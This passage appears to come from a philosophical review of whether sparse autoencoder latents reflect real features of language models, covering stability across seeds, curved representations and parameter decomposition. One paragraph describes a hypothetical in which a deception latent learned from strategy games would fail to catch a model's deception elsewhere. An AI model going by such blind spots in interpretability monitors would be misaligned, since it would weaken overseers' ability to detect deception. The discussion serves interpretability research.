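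An artificial example produced the same effect. The researchers created 80 features with directions spread through a 32-dimensional space and 20 more that all lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs found structure in the shared plane. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that while this shows a shared low-dimensional region can produce unstable latents, it doesn't show that such regions account for every unstable latent in a real model.

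They also repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents collapsed, but many latents still received high scores for their descriptions. Agreement between seeds is therefore better evidence than description scores that an SAE has found something the network learned.

To build a more stable dictionary, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and briefly trained the result. The new dictionary reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. Some of its latents became less reproducible during the extra training, so less stable directions apparently help with reconstruction.

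Later writers have adopted parts of this account. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite the recurring subspaces as a reason to look for explanations above the level of single latents, though they don't repeat the experiment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends that researchers report stability across seeds and describe a set of latents as "one valid approximate decomposition".

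The table gives the main measurements. A higher number in one row doesn't by itself mean better agreement than in another, because the rows use different networks and rules, and the averages are not shares of latents.

| What varied | Network and width | What counted as agreement | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both similarities at least 0.7 | 30% of latents | Paulo and Belrose |
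| Seed | Pythia 160M, 32,768 | Same rule | 42% of latents | Paulo and Belrose |
| Seed | Pythia 160M, 16,384 | Average similarity of one-to-one pairs | 0.80 | Song and colleagues |
| Seed | DINOv2 (images) | Average similarity of one-to-one pairs | About 0.5 | Fel and colleagues |
| Seed | GPT-2, 16,384, TopK | Decoder similarity of at least 0.7 in at least 95% of other runs | 52% of latents | Gerasimov and colleagues |
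| Seed | GPT-2, 16,384, standard SAE | Same rule | 76% to 81% of latents | Gerasimov and colleagues |
| Seed | GPT-2, 16,384, unstable latents only | How well one run's main directions account for another run's latents | Almost as well as that run's own | Gerasimov and colleagues |
| Amount of data, 50 or 500 million activations | Gemma 2 2B | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both similarities above 0.7 | 29% (TopK variant), 47% (standard SAE) | Ghosh and colleagues |
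| Width, 4,096 against every larger width to 131,072 | Two embedding models | One-to-one pairs with decoder similarity of at least 0.7 | 73% and 69% of the narrow dictionary | Peng and colleagues |
| Training texts | Two embedding models, 16,384 | Same rule | 26% to 59% of latents, against at most 15% for PCA | Peng and colleagues |

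## What agreement between dictionaries would prove

Many latents recur when researchers change a dictionary's seed, width or training text, and some subspaces recur even when individual latents don't. A realist can take this as evidence that the dictionaries capture something in the network. The strength of that evidence depends on what else could have produced the agreement.

### The argument from independent detection

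Besides his argument about manipulating electrons, Ian Hacking also argued from coincidence. If several microscopes that work by different physical processes all show the same tiny structure, it would be a strange coincidence if they were all producing the same false image. *Entity Realism Meets Perspectivism*, which connects this argument with Giere's work, credits William Wimsatt and Markus Eronen with developing it into a general criterion called robustness. Eronen defines a thing as robust for a scientific community at a given time to the extent that its members can detect it, measure it, derive it, produce it or explain things with it in a variety of independent ways.

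Robustness can be evidence even for things we can't manipulate. Nobody can use a galaxy as a laboratory tool, but optical and radio telescopes can both detect one. Giere called such cases overlapping perspectives. He accepted them as good evidence that something is there, but he denied that they give knowledge free of any perspective, because "multiplying perspectives does not eliminate perspectives". *Entity Realism Meets Perspectivism* goes further than Giere by treating overlap as the main reason to believe in unobservable things, one that grows stronger as more independent perspectives agree.

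A comparison of probabilities shows how much the argument depends on independence. Let $F$ mean that the network has a certain feature, and let $D_1$ and $D_2$ mean that two methods each report it. Together the reports favour $F$ by the factor

$$\frac{P(D_1, D_2 \mid F)}{P(D_1, D_2 \mid \text{not } F)} = \frac{P(D_1 \mid F)}{P(D_1 \mid \text{not } F)} \times \frac{P(D_2 \mid D_1, F)}{P(D_2 \mid D_1, \text{not } F)}$$

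Suppose that each method reports the feature 80% of the time when it is present and 10% of the time when it is absent. One report then raises the odds that the feature is present by a factor of 8, and two independent reports raise them by a factor of 64. If the second method repeats half of the first one's false reports, the factor drops to 12.8. If it always copies the first method, the factor is 8, the same as for a single report.

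### What the dictionaries have in common

A latent that recurs across seeds isn't an accident of the SAE's starting weights, and one that recurs across widths doesn't depend on a particular width. Stability collapses in the GPT-2 with random weights, so the SAE and the text alone can't produce it.

All of these experiments use SAEs trained to reconstruct activations with few active latents, and all rely on the assumption that features are linear directions. Hacking's microscopes work on different physical principles, whereas dictionaries of different widths are more like one microscope used at several magnifications, where a flaw in the lens would affect every image.

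The flaw could also come from the text used to train the SAEs. The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* describes a hypothetical language model whose training text contained nothing from Wikipedia. An SAE is then trained on the model's activations for text that does include Wikipedia. The SAE will probably learn latents for things like Wikipedia's citation format. According to the post, these wouldn't be features of the model, because the format wasn't in its training text and so the model hasn't reserved any directions for it. SAEs of other widths would presumably learn similar latents, since they would be trained on the same text.

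I find this example less clear than the author does, because a model might represent an unfamiliar format by combining features it already has. The post's other example avoids this difficulty. Suppose an SAE is trained on a model playing two strategy games, *Civilization* and *Risk*, and learns a latent for strategic deception. The model has no such feature, and its deception comes from a more general feature for power dynamics. Monitoring the latent would miss deception that this general feature caused outside the games. Training more dictionaries on the same games wouldn't reveal the problem, even if they agreed closely.

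One proposed test doesn't rely on the data set. Someone receives five real latents and five invented ones with similar properties, and has to tell them apart using the network and perhaps a single prompt. This is possible in toy networks because the weights visibly line up with the features. If someone could identify a latent as real this way, that would support it in a way that matching dictionaries can't, however many there are.

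### How dictionaries can agree about a curve

Dictionaries can agree with each other even if the assumption that features are straight directions is wrong. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes curved structures in the activations of language models. One represents temperature. A latent for cold weather is active at one end and a latent for extreme heat at the other, but no single latent covers the whole structure.

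Goodfire first trained an SAE on artificial data that contained spheres, doughnuts, Möbius strips and other shapes. The SAE represented the shapes in three ways, depending on how many latents it used for each reconstruction. Sometimes each point got its own latent ("shattering"), and sometimes a few latents served as coordinates for the whole shape ("compact capture"). Between these extremes, latents covered overlapping regions of different sizes ("dilution"). The researchers found dilution in real networks, and they recovered whole shapes in Llama 3.1 8B by grouping latents whose activity was statistically linked. They compare single latents to the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant and mistake it for something else.

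A perspectival realist may like this comparison, since each of the men does learn something about the elephant. But a simple example shows that dictionaries can agree almost perfectly and still misrepresent the number of features. Suppose that a network represents some property by a position on a circle,

$$\mathbf{x} = (\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta)$$

with every angle equally common, and that later layers use only this position. A dictionary covers the circle with $n$ evenly spaced latents, one of which is active at a time. No activation is more than $180°/n$ from the nearest latent, so the reconstruction loses at most $\sin^2(180°/n)$ of its squared length. That is 50% for 4 latents, 6.7% for 12 and 1.7% for 24. Every increase in width helps, and no number of latents is the natural place to stop.

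Suppose that two SAEs with different seeds each learn 12 latents. The circle has no starting point, so one set may be rotated relative to the other by any amount. Even so, every latent has a partner in the other set within 15 degrees, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97. If a third SAE learns 24 latents, each of the 12 has a partner there within 7.5 degrees, with a similarity of at least 0.99. By the usual threshold of 0.7, all the latents in the narrower dictionaries recur across both seeds and widths. But the network doesn't have 12 separate features, since the number of pieces the circle is divided into depends on the width, and where the boundaries fall depends on the seed.

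The dictionaries do agree on something true, because the plane that contains the circle matters to the network, and each latent tracks one arc fairly well. To find out whether the arcs are separate features, researchers would have to compare their exact positions across many seeds. The positions should stay the same if the arcs are separate features and vary if they are arbitrary pieces of the circle. Even this test could mislead researchers if some positions came up much more often than others in the text, because the SAEs might then divide the circle at the same points every time.

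### Starting from the network's parameters

A method that didn't rebuild activations would provide a more independent check. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed one that decomposes the network's weights. They treat all the weights as one long vector and split it into parameter components that add up to it. Each component should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any given input.

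A component is a step in the network's computation, whereas a latent is supposed to be evidence of something the network represents. Braun and colleagues suggest connecting the two by defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular component. Under that definition, "cat or car" would be a feature only if the network had a component devoted to that combination.

They also argue that their method should avoid feature splitting. An SAE-like method can describe a simple layer with more and more specialised latents, but their method can't add extra components freely because the components have to add up to the real weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tested a later version of the method on a toy network that compresses five inputs into two dimensions, then passes the result through an identity matrix, which leaves it unchanged. The method found five components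 for the compression, one for each input, but only two for the identity matrix. This is the right answer because the identity matrix carries all five inputs without treating any of them separately.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a further version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of pieces,

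$$W \approx \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c \mathbf{v}_c^{\top}$$

where piece $c$ reads from the activation along $\mathbf{v}_c$ and writes its result along $\mathbf{u}_c$. A second network learns which pieces each input needs. The researchers then remove the others, wholly or partly, in many combinations, including combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible. If the output stays about the same, the pieces really were unnecessary. This discourages splitting, because a needlessly specialised piece would interfere whenever it was left in for an input it wasn't meant for.

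The method's results on width are encouraging for ordinary realists. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces over an eightfold range, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. They compared this with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to imitate what a layer computes. The transcoders used nearly all their latents, whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000.

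The number of pieces was stable across seeds, but the pieces varied much more. The average similarity between a piece and its closest match was 0.48 for the directions the pieces write and 0.52 for the directions they read, compared with about 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81. They scored only 0.44 when they learned from the model's final output, as the parameter method does, so the training goal may explain much of the difference.

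Bushnaq and colleagues also checked for splitting directly. Only 2.7% of the pieces in their smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57% of latents for one type of transcoder. But pieces from separate runs were rarely similar, so few could have had several matches even if they had split.

Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct set of mechanisms. They think a range of decompositions may describe its workings equally well, and they care more about accuracy than about agreement between seeds. Their own decomposition isn't fully accurate yet. A long enough search found sets of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal changed the output drastically.

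Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (*Weights Read and Write Features*, 2026) tested whether the pieces agree with SAE latents. They trained a separate SAE at the output of one weight matrix and paired each of 200 pieces with the latent it affected most. A language model then compared the texts that activated the piece with those that activated the latent, and scored their similarity in meaning from 1 (different) to 3 (similar). Pairs using pieces from Bushnaq and colleagues' method scored 0.31 higher than random pairs on GPT-2 Small, 0.17 higher on Qwen-3-8B, and about the same on Gemma 2 2B. The largest possible difference is 2.

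These low scores are only weak evidence against SAEs, because the parameter method may not work well yet on larger models. On the two larger models, the pieces had little recognisable meaning. A language model trying to pick out the one text of five that didn't belong with a piece did about as well as guessing. In the small four-layer model, though, the pieces were about as coherent as transcoder latents.

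Cao and colleagues' own parameter method scored 1.02 on GPT-2 Small, 0.61 on Qwen and 0.30 on Gemma. But it learns its weight components together with a sparse dictionary of activations, so it shares the SAE's main assumptions. Bushnaq and colleagues' method is only partly independent of the SAE, since it also favours having few parts active at once, and its parts read and write along straight directions.

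Another result from Cao and colleagues may be the closest thing to Hacking's microscopes. In 2022, other researchers worked out which of GPT-2 Small's attention heads (units that move information between tokens) help it choose the right name to complete a sentence. Cao and colleagues' method found weight components for several of the same operations, and removing two of these components suppressed the behaviour known from one of the heads. The two methods are quite different, although Cao and colleagues knew what they were looking for. One component responds to tokens that follow any name, but they had expected something more specific, such as tokens that follow "John". The methods therefore agreed about what this part of the network does, but did not settle how finely to divide it.

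### Realism about larger structures

If subspaces recur and the latents within them don't, perhaps realists should believe in the subspaces. Hu and colleagues argue for something similar, that researchers should treat their choice of what to study (neurons, latents or circuits) as a hypothesis that results can overturn. They cite studies in which a circuit carried out much the same algorithm in models of different sizes, but with different components.

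This resembles structural realism, the view that science is a more reliable guide to the relations among things than to the things themselves. It also gives up part of what perspectival realism about features was meant to defend, because a subspace is only a place where the network might represent something. Someone could find in every analysis that a network uses the same 20 dimensions without knowing what it uses them for.

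Researchers can sometimes give a broad description of the region that unstable latents share. In GPT-2 these latents mostly concern spelling, so it's reasonable to believe that the network represents something about spelling in that region. But this doesn't show whether the network has a feature for words that begin with "Tor". Agreement on a larger region is also weaker evidence, since the whole activation space is the same for every dictionary.

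A curve can carry more information than a subspace. The temperature curve shows which temperatures the network represents as close together, and researchers can recover that order from a group of latents even if they have no reason to think "extreme heat" is a separate feature. Realism about the larger structure is then still realism about a feature, temperature, though no single latent in the dictionary represents it.

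### Agreement between different networks

Separately trained networks can agree as well. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks with different goals and training data, including image and text networks, are converging on one statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. To compare two networks, they checked whether inputs that lie close together in one also lie close together in the other.

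Critics have since replied that these networks all learn from photographs, text and code that people produced. The networks may be converging on the world as people record it, or they may be converging because they are built and trained in similar ways. This is the independence problem again, but now the networks and their data may share mistakes, as well as the dictionaries.

Even if the hypothesis is true, it concerns agreement between different networks rather than between dictionaries for the same network. If two surveyors measure the same house and their figures differ, at least one has made a mistake. If they measure two houses built to the same plan, their figures may also agree, but a difference could mean that the builders departed from the plan. Similarly, two networks can represent temperature differently, and researchers can describe both correctly. But if two dictionaries for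 one network imply different accounts of how it represents temperature, at least one account is wrong, or the question has no definite answer.

Disagreement between networks therefore doesn't count against realism about the features of either one. Agreement between them gives some indirect support, because a latent that recurs in several networks is unlikely to be an accident of one network's training. But the hypothesis is mainly about whether networks capture the structure of the world, and a quantity such as temperature can be real without a given network representing it.

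### If the dictionaries agreed completely

The perspectival realist seems to face a dilemma. If dictionaries of every reasonable width contained the same latents, and parameter methods found matching parts, researchers would know what the network's features were. This would be ordinary realism, since the choice of dictionary would matter no more than the choice between two accurate thermometers. If the dictionaries shared nothing, the objections about instrumentalism and relativism would return.

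*Entity Realism Meets Perspectivism* discusses a 2017 argument by Chakravartty that turns the first half of this dilemma into a general objection. Astronomers assign arbitrary colours to radiation from distant galaxies, so images of a galaxy can look quite different. If the images are all of one galaxy, belief in that galaxy doesn't depend on any one of them. Chakravartty argues that when scientists can infer from several representations to something behind them all, perspectivism collapses into a non-perspectival view.

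*Entity Realism Meets Perspectivism* replies that something can go beyond every current perspective without being independent of every possible one. For example, many independent measurements agree that the speed of light is constant, but the paper holds that this is true only within special relativity, and that physicists needed general relativity, a broader theory, to see the limit.

This reply fits SAEs to some extent. The assumption of straight directions is a condition that dictionaries share, and the work on curves shows how researchers might discover its limits. But, as with Massimi's account of justification, the perspective is then SAE research as a whole rather than a dictionary of one width. The work on curves also explained the latents as fragments of the curves, so it didn't leave one truth for people who use latents and another for people who study curves.

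Chakravartty also argues that limited knowledge doesn't have to be perspectival. He quotes the philosopher Peter Lipton: "Completeness and objectivity are orthogonal." For example, a detector that responds only to charge and motion can still show that charged bodies exert forces on one another, and this fact doesn't depend on the detector.

The other half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because agreement between dictionaries is evidence for a feature but isn't required for the feature to exist. *Entity Realism Meets Perspectivism* allows that a real thing can go unrecognised when scientists lack the right instruments, and a narrow dictionary may similarly have no latent for a rare feature. If a latent appears in only one dictionary but passes careful experiments on the network, a realist can still believe that it corresponds to a feature. The objections return only when the sole evidence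 for a latent is how well its dictionary performs.

### A shared core and a choice of detail

Measured agreement between dictionaries is partial, which suggests that whatever they share is real, but that how finely to divide it depends on what people want to know. For example, someone studying how a model writes about frost might divide the cold end of the temperature curve finely and ignore the rest, while someone else might prefer to divide the whole curve evenly.

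An ordinary realist can agree with all of this. Once people have decided where to draw the divisions, facts about the network determine which division an activation falls into. People's interests determine which question they ask, but not which answer is true. The middle answer needs to include a claim that the ordinary realist would reject if it is to be more than realism with partial descriptions.

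Giere pointed out that the parts of a system a model leaves out may be causally connected to the parts it includes. Chakravartty grants this but denies that it makes the resulting knowledge perspectival. Dictionaries are an unusually good example for Giere because, through feature absorption, adding one latent can change what another responds to. Describing the back of a house, by contrast, doesn't change a correct description of the front. But adding a latent changes only the dictionary, and the network responds to its input exactly as before.

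Another candidate is the claim that no level of detail is the network's own. This does conflict with realists who expect to find atomic features. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition has a stable number of pieces, but that number depends partly on their choices, so it doesn't rule the claim out. They looked for pieces of one simple form, and their method for grouping pieces into larger components has a setting that trades the number of components against their complexity. They also suggest that a future version could describe the same computation at several levels of detail. Whether any level is the network's own is still an open question. If none is, that is a fact about networks whatever dictionary people use, and an ordinary realist can accept it.

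The middle answer also doesn't cover every disagreement. Whether a network stores colour and shape separately isn't a question about how much detail to include, so the answer doesn't depend on anyone's interests.

To establish more than that each dictionary is a partial description, a perspectival realist would need two dictionaries that each give knowledge of the same network but cannot be combined in a single account. None of the cases here meets that condition, because a single account can include both a temperature curve and the regions that latents pick out on it, or both a general feature and its special cases.
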